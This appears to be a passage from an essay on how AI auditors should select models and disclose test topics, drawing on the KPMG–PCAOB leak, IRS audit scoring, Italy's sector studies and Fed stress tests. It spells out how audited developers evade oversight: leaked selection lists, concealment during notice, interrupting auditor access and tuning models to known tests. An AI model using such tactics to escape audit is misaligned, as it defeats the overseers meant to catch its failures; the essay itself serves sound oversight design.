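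The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how senior KPMG staff then obtained the PCAOB's plans. KPMG admitted the facts. The information came from three people:

- In 2015 KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB team that inspected it. He brought the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus areas for each, and the criteria for choosing them.
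- A second PCAOB official sent him confidential information while he was urging KPMG to hire her. She joined a few months later.
- A third official, who stayed at the PCAOB, had just missed a promotion when he called her in March 2016 and read out the names of 13 clients. In early 2017 he passed on the plans for that year too, including a list of 47 audits.

The timing of each list determined what KPMG could do with it. By the time KPMG had the 2015 list, it had locked the files of all but two of the audits, and it doesn't seem to have changed any files. But it told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits so they could prepare better answers. It also gave the selection criteria to a consultant who was building a model to predict the next year's inspections.

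The 2016 names arrived at a better time for KPMG, which had already issued its reports on these audits but was still within the 45 days that the rules allow for assembling the final files. Staff from the national office reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. To hide the reason, they told colleagues that this was routine work on all 35 banks in an internal program.

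The PCAOB's inspectors then had no criticism of how KPMG had audited the banks' general reserves for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years. They singled out two of the audits as unusually good. After learning about the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks and found deficiencies in the audits of bad-loan reserves at six of them. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the banks were different, but it suggests that the good results were largely due to the list.

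The 2017 list would have been the most useful, because the audits were still under way. But a partner who had received a tip became suspicious, and KPMG's management reported the matter to the PCAOB before anybody could change the relevant papers. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training exams.

Revising the work papers in 2016 was gaming, since investors already had the audit reports. The 2017 case is less clear. KPMG assigned extra staff to two of the audits on the preliminary list, and if they did the work properly, those audits may have improved. But KPMG chose them because the PCAOB was going to inspect them, not because they most needed the extra staff.

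### When notice made no difference

The best evidence against surprise inspections comes from Danish hospitals. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) invited every public hospital in Denmark to join a randomized trial, and 23 (77%) agreed. Accreditation surveyors, who check hospitals against national standards, made unannounced visits to twelve of them and announced visits to the other eleven. The researchers expected the unannounced visits to reveal more failures, but they found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators.

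With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The hospitals had also volunteered, and those that agreed to unannounced visits may have had less to hide. Another possible explanation is that a hospital can't do much about many of the things surveyors check, such as staff training or years of patient records, between the announcement and the visit. If so, keeping the date secret gains very little.

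Australia has required short-notice assessments of its hospitals since July 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for a study that is still collecting data, lists some of the tricks hospitals use during assessments. Hospitals put their most compliant staff on duty, distract assessors from some problem areas, and arrange the timetable to keep assessors away from others. Short notice should make at least the staffing trick harder, but Scanlan and colleagues say there is little evidence that short-notice assessments work.

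Announced visits can also produce better information. In Nordic Labour Journal's *A shift in work-related crime*, an official at Norway's labor inspectorate explains that firms with notice have time to prepare and to talk to the inspectors. She adds that unannounced visits don't solve everything, because workers have fled building sites during those too. An AI auditor that wants to understand why a company made a safety decision needs to talk to the people who made it, and they may be away when the auditor arrives unannounced.

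*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports a small field experiment in Norway in which announcing more frequent audits had no effect on firms' compliance, while actually being audited raised it substantially. This doesn't fit easily with the theory of random audits, though the firms may not have believed the announcement or paid attention to it. Either way, an AI auditor probably shouldn't expect a published audit rate to change developers' behavior much until they have seen it carry out some audits.

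### How an AI auditor could reveal its draw

A developer can see much of what an auditor must do before an audit starts. The auditor asks for accounts and documents, gets its staff approved and books specialists. In Transluce's pilot, for example, OpenAI approves the staff beforehand. If an auditor asked a developer to approve two virologists, the developer could guess that an audit was coming and what it would cover.

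A developer can learn just as much from not getting a request. In the earlier example, each of ten models has a 40% chance of an audit. Suppose the auditor asks for extra accounts for 90% of the models it is about to examine and, for unrelated reasons, for 10% of the others. A developer that gets a request can now put its chance of an audit at 86%, while one that doesn't can put it at 7%. At 7%, violating is worth about 3.3, out of a maximum of 4. The auditor can avoid this by sending the same requests to all ten developers on the same day, whether or not it will use the answers.

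Embedded evaluators work on the company's systems, so the company may be able to see which training runs they look at. To hide their choices, evaluators could copy the records of every run and choose among them privately, or open many more than they plan to study. They should also avoid predictable habits. A team that always reviews new training runs on Mondays, or looks only at models close to release, gives the company a chance to do what the fish vendors did and put anything questionable somewhere else.

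The timing of fixed-term assessments is also fairly predictable. OpenAI knows that Transluce will be there for six weeks from early December and that Apollo's team has four months. This advance notice matters less for Transluce's review of OpenAI's existing tests, which would be hard to improve quickly, than it would for a review of how carefully staff respond to safety alerts. An assessor doing that kind of review should look at how staff handled alerts before it arrived.

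A developer that controls an auditor's access can also interrupt it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether US local governments shut down air monitors when they expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that seemed to be shut down at those times. An AI auditor could lose access for innocent reasons, such as a server failure, but it should still record every interruption, publish the total, and make up the lost time on days it chooses.

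### Staff who move between auditor and developer

KPMG got all its information from three people, two of whom went to work for the firm. AI auditors face a similar risk, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models and the companies that build them are obvious employers for those who do. Someone who leaves an auditor for one of these companies might know what the auditor has currently selected for inspection and its reasons, and have a good idea of what it tends to miss.

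The draw is the easiest of these to replace, because the auditor can discard it and make a new one when someone who knows it leaves. Leaked selection criteria are a bigger loss, since the PCAOB couldn't easily invent a new way of deciding which audits were risky. This is a reason to choose at random from a published list, because the rule is already public and a former employee can give away only a draw that will soon be out of date.

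Cutting off departing employees' access on their last day is too late. The first PCAOB official copied files shortly before he left, and the second was sharing information before KPMG had made her an offer. An auditor should require staff to say when they start discussing a job with a developer, and remove them from that developer's audits immediately. Staff may not disclose these talks, which is a reason to limit the full draw to two or three people and to log who opens it.

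A waiting period would also help. The SEC made KPMG hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, and barred that consultant from any other professional relationship with KPMG during the engagement and for two years afterward. AI auditors could put a similar clause in their staff contracts, but they would have to pay more, because talented people will be reluctant to take a job that rules out some of the best-paid work in their field for two years. Six months might be long enough to protect a selection that is redrawn every quarter, but not to protect knowledge of the auditor's methods.

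None of this would have stopped the third official, who never changed jobs. An auditor can look for such leaks by adding a few models to the draw at the last minute and comparing their results with the rest. The PCAOB's ten extra inspections allowed a similar comparison, but it did them only after it knew about the leak, to replace the inspections KPMG had known about in advance. With only a handful of AI models a year, an auditor would need to find a large difference to prove a leak.

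### The cost of short notice

An auditor that needs weeks to arrange access cannot easily surprise a developer, because the request gives the developer notice and time to conceal violations. The auditor could test the public version of the model without asking, but it would learn less and might miss violations.

Suppose that developers can conceal 60% of violations with three weeks' notice and 10% with none. An audit with full access finds 70% of the violations that remain, and an audit of the public version finds 45%. With the same gains and penalties as before, the audit rates needed to deter violations are:

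| Arrangement | Violations not concealed | Found if not concealed | Found overall | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks' notice, full access | 40% | 70% | 28% | 71% |
| No notice, public version only | 90% | 45% | 41% | 49% |
| No notice, full access already in place | 90% | 70% | 63% | 32% |

A surprise audit is worth having here even if it is much less thorough. But advance notice does almost no harm if a developer can't easily conceal the violation in three weeks, such as a dangerous ability in a model already on sale. The first arrangement would then also find 63%, which may be roughly what happened in the Danish hospitals.

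The third arrangement combines the advantages of the other two, but every developer has to set up access, including those the auditor won't examine this quarter. Suppose this takes 20 staff-days per developer, and keeping it ready takes 2 days a quarter after that. Ten developers would spend 260 staff-days in the first year. Arranging access from scratch for four audits a quarter would take 320, so permanent access could take less time if it carries over from one model to the next. The security risk is more serious, since each permanent connection to an unreleased model is another way for someone to steal it.

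An auditor can also make notice safer by securing the evidence first. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report, instead of using the full 45 days allowed. An AI developer could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the finished model and its safety records on the day of release, before the auditor draws which models to inspect. If that model is picked, the auditor can give three weeks' notice and then check that nobody has altered the files. The auditor would still need to arrive unannounced to check anything it has to see as it happens, such as whether staff investigate an alert at two in the morning.

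## What tax agencies publish and withhold about audit selection

An auditor that selects AI models at random gives no extra attention to those most likely to cause harm. The usual alternative is to rank cases by a risk score, which the auditor computes from data about each case. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has scored tax returns with a secret formula since at least the 1970s. Italy, by contrast, gave small firms free software that showed them how much revenue to declare to avoid suspicion.

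### How the IRS scores a return

The formula is called the discriminant function, or DIF. It works roughly like this:

1. The IRS picks a random sample of returns and examines them almost line by line. These research audits now belong to the National Research Program.
2. Statisticians look for the combination of entries that best separates the returns with large errors from the rest.
3. A computer uses the resulting formula to score the returns that come in each year. A higher score means that an audit is more likely to change the tax owed.
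4. Staff look through the high-scoring returns and choose which to audit and what to ask about.

In its textbook form, a discriminant function is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is an entry on the return, such as income or a deduction, and each w is its weight. A large charitable deduction might raise the score, but the IRS doesn't say whether it does or by how much.

A high score does not guarantee an audit. In fiscal year 2013, the IRS flagged about 1.6 million returns through its main route to in-person audits of individuals and small businesses, and selected about 77,500 of them, or 5%. FairTax's *GAO Faults IRS Audit Selection Process* quotes these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

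Research audits made up only about 2% of audited returns for 2014, and numbered 13,500 to 15,500 a year between 2010 and 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). But the DIF depends on them, because ordinary audits are mostly of returns that the IRS already suspected. If the formula gives low scores to a new kind of evasion, ordinary audits will rarely find it, and a formula retrained on their results will keep giving it low scores.

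In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), wanted the IRS to use ordinary audit results to improve the DIF. The IRS disagreed, partly because the research audits already supported its formula. TIGTA has a point that throwing away so many results is wasteful, but using them to supplement the random sample is safer than using them to replace it.

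### What is public and what is secret

The IRS publishes quite a lot about its audits:

| Item | Public? |
|---|---|
| Staff manual | Mostly |
| Guides to auditing particular industries | Yes |
| Audit rates by income and type of return | Yes |
| Share of audits that change nothing | Yes |
| Some of the outside data it uses, such as child custody records | Yes |
| Statistical tables from research audits | Yes |
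| Research audit data used to build the formula | No |
| Formula, weights and cut-off scores | No |
| A particular taxpayer's score | No |

The IRS publishes audit rates by income. For 2018 returns, it reported auditing 0.25% of people with incomes between $25,000 and $50,000 and 8.7% of those with $10 million or more. It also publishes industry guides, which resemble an AI auditor's list of test topics. One explains how examiners look for unreported sales in businesses that take a lot of cash. An owner who reads it learns what an examiner would check but not whether the business will be audited, and the easiest way to prepare is often to keep honest books.

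The government has also published evidence on how well the formula works. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, evaluated the DIF by measuring how closely scores matched the changes in tax that audits produced. Outsiders can use this correlation to judge how good the score is, but a tax evader can learn almost nothing from it.

### The law that protects the formula

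Congress created the legal basis for this secrecy in response to two lawsuits. Susan and Philip Long had used the Freedom of Information Act to request data from the IRS's random audits. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the IRS had to release its computer tapes as long as nobody could use them to identify individual taxpayers. The IRS reasonably feared that people could use the data to discover the DIF formula, since anyone with the training data and a basic knowledge of statistics could try to build something similar.

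In 1981, Congress added a sentence to section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code that protects the standards for selecting returns and any data used to set them. Under the U.S. Code (2021), no law requires their disclosure if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of taxes. The judges had no doubt that Congress was targeting the Longs' cases.

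The government then argued that a court only had to check that the Secretary had made this determination, not whether it was right. The judges rejected that in the Ninth Circuit's *Long v. IRS* (1984) and set out what the IRS had to do:

- It must show that the records are selection standards, or data for setting them.
- It must explain in detailed sworn statements why their release would pose a substantial risk to tax enforcement. The burden of proof is on the IRS.
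- The judge must decide the question afresh, though with some deference to the IRS's expertise.
- If the public evidence isn't enough, the judge can inspect the documents in private and hear from the IRS without the other side present.

The IRS met this standard in *Long v. Internal Revenue Service* (1989). After 14 years of litigation, the Ninth Circuit let the agency withhold the tapes it had used to build the DIF. The judges accepted the lower court's finding that releasing even part of the data could reveal enough about the formula to risk serious harm.

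The protection extends to individual scores. In a 2019 email, published by Tax Notes as *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), IRS lawyers advised withholding a DIF score in a lawsuit because the score is itself a selection standard. This makes sense because many scores together could reveal the formula, even if withholding a single taxpayer's score seems excessive. If the formula were a weighted sum of 50 entries plus a constant, someone with the scores for 51 sufficiently different returns could work out all the weights.

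The Longs had more success getting statistics. Public Citizen's *Long v. IRS (II)* explains that a 1976 court order required the IRS to give Susan Long statistical data on request. The IRS did so for many years but stopped in 2004, and she had to go back to court to enforce the order. Outsiders can check the IRS's audits through totals and averages, but even an agency that has promised to publish them may need outside pressure to do so.

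### How selection works in 2026

The IRS still uses the DIF, but it has added machine-learning models. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes four of them. One now does part of the staff's work in step 4 by suggesting the three most promising issues on an individual's return, though the examiner can ignore its suggestions. The IRS says this freed 14 employees to do audits. Another picks out unusual returns from corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets, and a third does similar work on large partnerships. The fourth, which was still a pilot at the time of the report, selects individual returns.

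These models mostly learn from current returns instead of past audits. They flag entries that don't fit with the rest of the return or with similar returns, so they can detect a trick that no auditor has seen before. But unusual returns may be legal, and the only way to find out is to audit some of them.

TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its new models did better than the old methods. The IRS had tested models before introducing them but wasn't tracking their performance afterward. The corporate model had been running since March 2021, but the division using it had no specific data on the results of its audits. The IRS agreed to measure performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance, but a federal website of inspectors' reports lists TIGTA's recommendations as open.

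In the pilot, the new selection model brought in more tax per hour of audit work than the old one, but a larger share of its audits found nothing wrong. Which model an agency prefers might therefore depend on whether it cares more about raising revenue or leaving honest people alone.

TIGTA's report is an example of tiered disclosure. The inspectors saw how the models worked, but the public version has rows of asterisks where it discusses the pilot model and the DIF. It includes the criticism but omits details that could help someone avoid an audit.

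The IRS keeps even the existence of some models secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. The IRS withheld 65 of them from public reporting because they were sensitive or exempt research projects. Forty-three of the 126 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them, a model produces a score or recommendation and an official decides what to do.

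Staff cuts may be a bigger problem than the models. The IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026). Officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data for training new models and for retraining old ones when tax law changes. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing returns because it might have nobody left to do the audits.

### Italy's disclosed thresholds

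Italy introduced sector studies in 1998 for the self-employed and for firms with up to €5.2 million in revenue. The tax agency estimated what each firm's revenue should be from details such as its costs, staff, equipment and location. Before filing, the firm could see this estimate, called "presumed revenue", by entering its details in a free program called Gerico. A firm that declared at least that amount was exempt from audits under the sector studies, though the agency could still audit it for other reasons.

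Knowing the threshold gave firms a reason to declare more if they were below it and less if they were above it. For example, suppose two firms each earn €130,000 and have a presumed revenue of €100,000, which is their threshold. Without knowing the threshold, one would declare €80,000 and the other €115,000. Once they know it, both declare €100,000, and the total rises from €195,000 to €200,000. But with two firms of the second kind for each of the first, the total would fall from €310,000 to €300,000.

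Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, work out when disclosure helps. In their model, the agency starts with a secret rule that audits all firms at the same rate, and each firm hides an amount e. The agency then announces a slightly lower audit rate for firms that declare their presumed revenue. Some such announcement will raise total declarations, with fewer audits, if

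e × f > 1 − F

Here 1 − F is the share of firms whose true revenue is more than e above the threshold. These firms will now hide a little more. The density of firms at exactly that point is f, and those firms will start declaring more to reach the threshold. If firms hide €30,000 each, 2% of firms are in each €1,000 band near that point and 40% are above it, the left side is 30 × 2% = 60%, which is more than 40%, so disclosure helps. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help where firms hide a lot and few are far above the threshold.

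They tested the idea on more than 26 million filings from 2007 to 2016. Far more firms than expected declared almost exactly their presumed revenue, especially in places with more tax evasion and in sectors that sell to consumers, where sales leave less of a paper trail. These firms bunched at a threshold to earn an exemption, unlike the Spanish firms described earlier, which bunched below one to avoid attention. Firms learned their thresholds months after the year had ended, so they were almost certainly adjusting the revenue they declared rather than their actual sales.

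A reform introduced sector by sector from 2011 provided a better test. It gave firms more protection from audits if they met their threshold and passed some accounting checks, and it threatened the rest with closer attention. As the theory predicts, firms moved toward their threshold from above and below. Declared profits were on average 16.2% higher over six years than in sectors still waiting for the reform. Declared revenue also rose, but declared costs rose by about 2% in the first year and 21% by the sixth, which offset some of the gain in taxable profit.

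This is good evidence that strengthening a disclosed rule raised declarations, but weaker evidence that disclosure works better than secrecy, because the study had no group of firms under a secret rule. Di Gregorio and colleagues instead infer the benefit of disclosure from a model in which each increase in the reward for meeting the threshold helps less than the one before. Under that model, if a late increase still helped, the first one must have helped too. In an earlier version of the paper, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) estimated the effect more directly and found that firms declared 6.3–7.7% more revenue than they would have with secret thresholds.

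Both estimates count what firms declared and leave out what audits recovered. The comparison therefore omits one benefit of a secret score like the DIF, which also helps an agency find evaders. *A strategic analysis of the Italian audit mechanism* argues that the sector studies made it easier for evaders to coordinate and led to an inefficient outcome for the country. For example, a firm earning twice its presumed revenue could look up how much it was fairly safe to declare.

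The biggest problem with applying Italy's approach to AI audits is that Italy's tax agency could succeed even if firms changed only their paperwork, because a firm that declares another €20,000 owes more tax. An AI developer that reports a better safety score without changing its model has gamed the audit and made nothing safer.

The Italian method could still work where honest reporting is itself the goal. For example, an auditor might estimate that a developer with a certain number of users should find about 40 serious incidents a year, and announce that it will look more closely at any developer reporting fewer. A developer that had been hiding incidents would then report more of them, but one with 70 incidents might report only 40.

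### The racial gap that secrecy helped to hide

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, and its selection formulas don't use it. Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014 and still found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which implies audit rates of roughly 1.2–1.7% for Black taxpayers and 0.4% for others.

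They first had to infer race from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, and Black people are twice as likely as others to have a taxpayer's first name, three times as likely to have her surname and twice as likely to live in her neighborhood. Multiplying the starting odds of 12:88 by 2 × 3 × 2 gives a probability of about 62% that she is Black. This assumes the three clues are independent within each racial group, which isn't quite true.

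Because the result is only a probability, the researchers calculated the gap in two ways. Weighting each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black tends to understate the gap, while fitting a straight line between that probability and the audit rate tends to overstate it. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. Data on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, supported this.

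#### Which program caused the gap

Much of the gap came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, and the DIF was not the main cause. Among claimants alone, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. The IRS selected about three-quarters of these audits through the Dependent Database, a program that flags returns using rules and secret risk scores, with no human review at the selection stage.

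To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random research audits to simulate different selection rules. Rules that targeted overclaimed credits, as the IRS's program does, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants. Rules that targeted the largest total amount of unpaid tax selected them less often. The claimants who owed the most were disproportionately non-Black people who had hidden a lot of business income. Auditing business income costs more but would have found more unpaid tax.

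The choice of target doesn't fully explain the actual gap, which was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would justify. One possible reason is that the data the IRS uses to check who a child lives with are less accurate for Black families. The IRS had shown some of the researchers how it selects returns, but its rules limited what they could disclose, so they couldn't settle the question publicly.

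#### How long it took to find out

The researchers found similar gaps in other years between 2010 and 2018, but their results only became public in January 2023. The gap went unmeasured for more than a decade, and perhaps much longer, since the high audit rate for this credit dates to a political deal in 1997. There were some clues, including a 2019 analysis of estimated audit rates by county, which found that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black. GAO had also criticized the IRS for not clearly defining "fairness" in its selection of returns.

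Stanford HAI (2023) attributes the delay to the privacy of tax returns and the secrecy of audit selection. In January 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess racial equity in their programs, and Treasury economists then gave the Stanford team access to anonymized data. Finding the answer took about two more years.

Publishing the formula might not have revealed the gap any sooner. The government had already said publicly that the program targeted overclaimed credits, but nobody could work out how this affected Black taxpayers without millions of returns and a random sample. An overseer looking for this kind of problem therefore needs data on individual cases as well as the rule. Correcting the problem also takes time. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the IRS had cut these audits but still needed to define its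 process for reducing the disparity.

### Why an AI auditor can't copy the DIF

The DIF works because the IRS has a huge number of similar cases. Every individual return uses the same form, and the IRS can learn from thousands of random audits a year. An AI auditor may have a few dozen models to choose from, which differ in size, purpose and design. If it examines ten at random and finds violations in two, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56% (a 95% confidence interval). With 200 violations in 1,000 cases, the range would be about 18% to 22%. Ten audits are too few to establish how common violations are, let alone to set reliable weights for a formula with 50 inputs.

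Models that look for unusual cases don't solve this. They need a standard for what is normal, and among 40 models that have little in common, nearly all would look unusual.

As with a secret threshold, a frontier developer that has several models reviewed each year could gradually work out a secret score. Taxpayers have much less chance, because at the 2014 audit rate the average American would be audited about once every 185 years. Tax preparers are a partial exception, since they see many clients' audits, but they don't see the scores. The IRS formula also doesn't have to change much from year to year, while an AI auditor's formula might be out of date before anyone had enough data to test it.

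The IRS can also audit any taxpayer without asking permission, a legal power that most AI auditors lack. A judge can inspect the IRS's reasons for secrecy, but if a private auditor keeps its score secret under a contract with the developer it audits, there may be nobody to inspect the auditor's reasons.

For now, an AI auditor could publish a short list of risk factors, such as new capabilities, recent incidents and weak security, and let experienced staff rank the models. The ranking can stay confidential until the audits start. The auditor should probably not build a secret formula, because there are too few cases for one to be nearly as precise as it would appear.

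### What does carry over

An AI auditor should publish what its ranking is designed to find. A list of the models most likely to fail may be quite different from a list of the models that would do the most harm if they failed, just as looking for overclaimed credits led the IRS to different people than looking for unpaid tax did. Publishing the target helps developers game the audit only a little, and it lets outsiders object if the auditor has chosen the wrong one.

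The standard from the Longs' case is also worth copying. An auditor that wants to withhold something should have to explain to its overseer, item by item, what harm disclosure would do, and let the overseer inspect the item in private. A general claim that its methods are confidential wouldn't be enough. Under this standard, the IRS kept its formula and training data but released its statistical tables.

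The most useful part of the IRS's practice is that it selects some audits at random, because an auditor that examines only the models it ranks highest can't find out what it is missing. Suppose an auditor can examine 10 of 40 models each year, and it picks the seven that rank highest and three at random from the other 33. After four years it would have done 28 targeted audits and 12 random ones. If it had found violations in 17 of the 28 and only one of the 12, the ranking would clearly be helping, but if it had found them in seven of the 12, the ranking might be no better than random selection.

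Twelve audits are only a crude check. Even if all of them were clean, as many as 22% of the lower-ranked models could still have violations. The random audits would also do little to deter violations, because each of those 33 models would have only a 9% chance of being picked, far below the 40% needed in the earlier example. They are meant to test the ranking, and an auditor that also wants to deter violations needs more of them.

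Random audits can also expose favoritism. If an auditor keeps ranking a friendly developer's models as safe, a random draw will eventually pick one of them, and the auditor would have trouble explaining a bad result. This works only if the draw is verifiable and the random audits are at least as thorough as the targeted ones. Less thorough random audits would miss more violations, which would make the ranking seem better than it was.

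The auditor can safely publish the size of the random share and the rate of violations in each group, because developers can't learn from either figure how to move down the ranking. The auditor will be tempted to drop random audits when it is short of staff, so the overseer should enforce the random share as it would a published audit rate.

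## How much to reveal about test content and results

After picking a model, an auditor has to decide what to tell the developer about the test and, later, about the score. This matters most when the auditor has time to test for only some possible failures, because a developer that knows which ones the auditor will test for can neglect the rest.

### Announcing the topics or hiding them

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to speed traps. If the police announce which stretches of a long road they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police hide, drivers slow down everywhere, unless a ticket is too unlikely to worry about, in which case they speed everywhere.

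Suppose an auditor can test for three of ten hazards, and the developer loses 10 for each hazard the auditor finds unfixed. If the auditor picks the three at random and keeps them secret, it has a 30% chance of testing for any given hazard, so the developer loses 3 on average for each one it leaves unfixed. If the auditor announces the three, the developer loses 10 for each of those it leaves unfixed and nothing for leaving any of the other seven.

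| Cost of fixing one hazard | Fixed if topics are hidden | Fixed if topics are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the topics works better when a fix costs less than 3, and announcing them works better when it costs between 3 and 10. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard leads abler students to learn more. In AI, the developers that find safety work hard are probably small companies with few safety staff. A larger penalty favors secrecy. If a failure cost 15 instead of 10, developers facing a hidden test would fix all ten hazards even when each fix costs 4.

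An auditor can also use differences in what hazards cost to fix. Suppose seven of the ten cost 2 and three cost 4. If the auditor keeps all the test topics secret, the developer fixes the seven cheaper hazards. But the auditor could announce that it will test one particular hazard that costs 4, and draw the other two topics in secret from the seven cheaper ones. Each of those seven then has a 29% chance of being tested, which is still enough to get it fixed, so the developer fixes eight hazards in total.

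The example assumes that the developer is penalized separately for each failure. A hidden test is much weaker when the audit ends in a single verdict, as many do. If each fix costs 2 and any number of failures costs 10 in total, a developer facing hidden topics can fix everything for 20 or fix nothing and lose 10, so it fixes nothing. Fixing only some of the hazards also costs it more than fixing none. If the topics are announced, it fixes three hazards for 6. An auditor that hides its topics should therefore attach a consequence to each hazard, such as a separate public grade.

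Here, a fix means actually repairing the problem a test finds. A developer that knows both the topic and the test items can instead tune its model to those items, so most test designers who publish their topics keep the items secret.

### When a regulator should hide its model from banks

Economists have studied this choice most closely for bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The regulator uses statistical models to predict the bank's losses. If the bank can see the models, it can buy assets whose risk they underestimate. If it can't, it may avoid good loans because it's afraid of failing the test.

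Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, model this as a game. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough prediction. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but that choice is good for society only if the asset would hold enough value in a crisis. A bank that picks the risky asset passes the test if the regulator's prediction is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and pay a cost.

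Say that the risky asset is worth 2 to the bank and failing costs it 6. Without seeing the prediction, it will invest only if its chance of passing is above 75%, because 0.75 × 2 equals 0.25 × 6. A second, bolder bank loses only 0.5 by failing, so it needs a chance of just 20%. The chances of passing might be:

| Risky asset | Does society want it? | Strict pass mark | Lenient pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
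| Bad | No | 10% | 40% |
| Decent | Yes | 60% | 85% |
| Good | Yes | 90% | 98% |

Under secrecy and the strict mark, the cautious bank buys only good assets and turns down decent ones. The regulator can solve this by switching to the lenient mark, so that the bank also buys decent assets but still avoids bad ones. Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full transparency if the regulator can freely adjust the pass mark.

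But the lenient mark leads the bold bank to buy bad assets too, and 40% of them pass, so no single mark suits both banks. If the regulator instead reveals its prediction in advance, both banks invest whenever they know they will pass. Some bad assets get through, but the cautious bank no longer avoids decent ones for fear of failing. Revealing the prediction works better when the banks are different enough and the regulator has to hold them to the same mark.

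A regulator can also reveal part of its prediction, for example by promising to tell the bank whenever the prediction is particularly high. A bank that hears nothing then infers that the asset will probably fail, and is less likely to buy it. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020) explains that an easy test with full secrecy is best if failing costs the bank a lot, and a hard test with partial disclosure is best if failing costs it little.

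AI developers face a similar choice in deciding how freely a model should answer questions about computer security. Detailed answers help people defend networks but also attack them. A developer that doesn't know where the auditor draws the line might make its model refuse most of these questions, including harmless ones. A lenient pass mark would help, but frontier developers differ a lot in how much a failed audit would hurt them, which favors openness. Failing also has few consequences in the voluntary American schemes, so the theoretical model would favor a hard test with some disclosure.

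Secrecy is valuable in this model because the bank knows more than the regulator, and fear of failing makes the bank use that knowledge. But AI developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are. A developer that has never measured whether its model helps with biological weapons can't respond sensibly to a hidden test for that ability, and might learn more from a description of what the auditor measures.

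### The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test models

The Federal Reserve has now chosen to be open about its annual stress test, which covers most US banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Since 2020, the result has helped set how much capital each bank must hold. A bank's stress capital buffer is the projected fall in its capital ratio, from its starting level to its lowest point in the test's imaginary recession, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 12.5%, falls to 9.7% and plans dividends worth 0.4% has a buffer of 3.2%. If it had $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and could make its projected fall look half a percentage point smaller, it would need $5 billion less capital.

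Until 2019 the Fed described its models only in broad terms. It then began to publish some equations and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks wanted more disclosure, and several of their trade groups sued in December 2024. Hintze (2026) says they complained that opaque models made the results volatile and sometimes unjust.

In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing nearly everything. According to the staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the documents would contain each model's equations, variables and coefficients, its assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives the staff had considered. The Fed would also take public comment every year on the scenario and any material change to a model. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected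 capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

The staff expected outsiders to find mistakes, banks to plan better, and investors to judge banks' risks more accurately. They also acknowledged that banks might all come to rely on the same models, and that the Fed might be slower to correct a model while risks built up where it was too lenient.

The Fed would publish its draft scenario around 15 October but test banks on their balance sheets as of 30 September, so banks would see the scenario too late to rearrange their assets for it. This timing is worth copying, but it protects only the scenario, which changes from test to test, because the models would be public all year.

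Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the proposal, made ten objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects banks to buy assets whose risk the models underestimate and to take out temporary hedges that would be unrealistic in a real crisis. He thinks public comment will ratchet requirements down, because banks will object to whatever raises them and keep quiet about whatever lowers them. He also points out that once the Fed has published the models, it can't make them secret again without changing them substantially.

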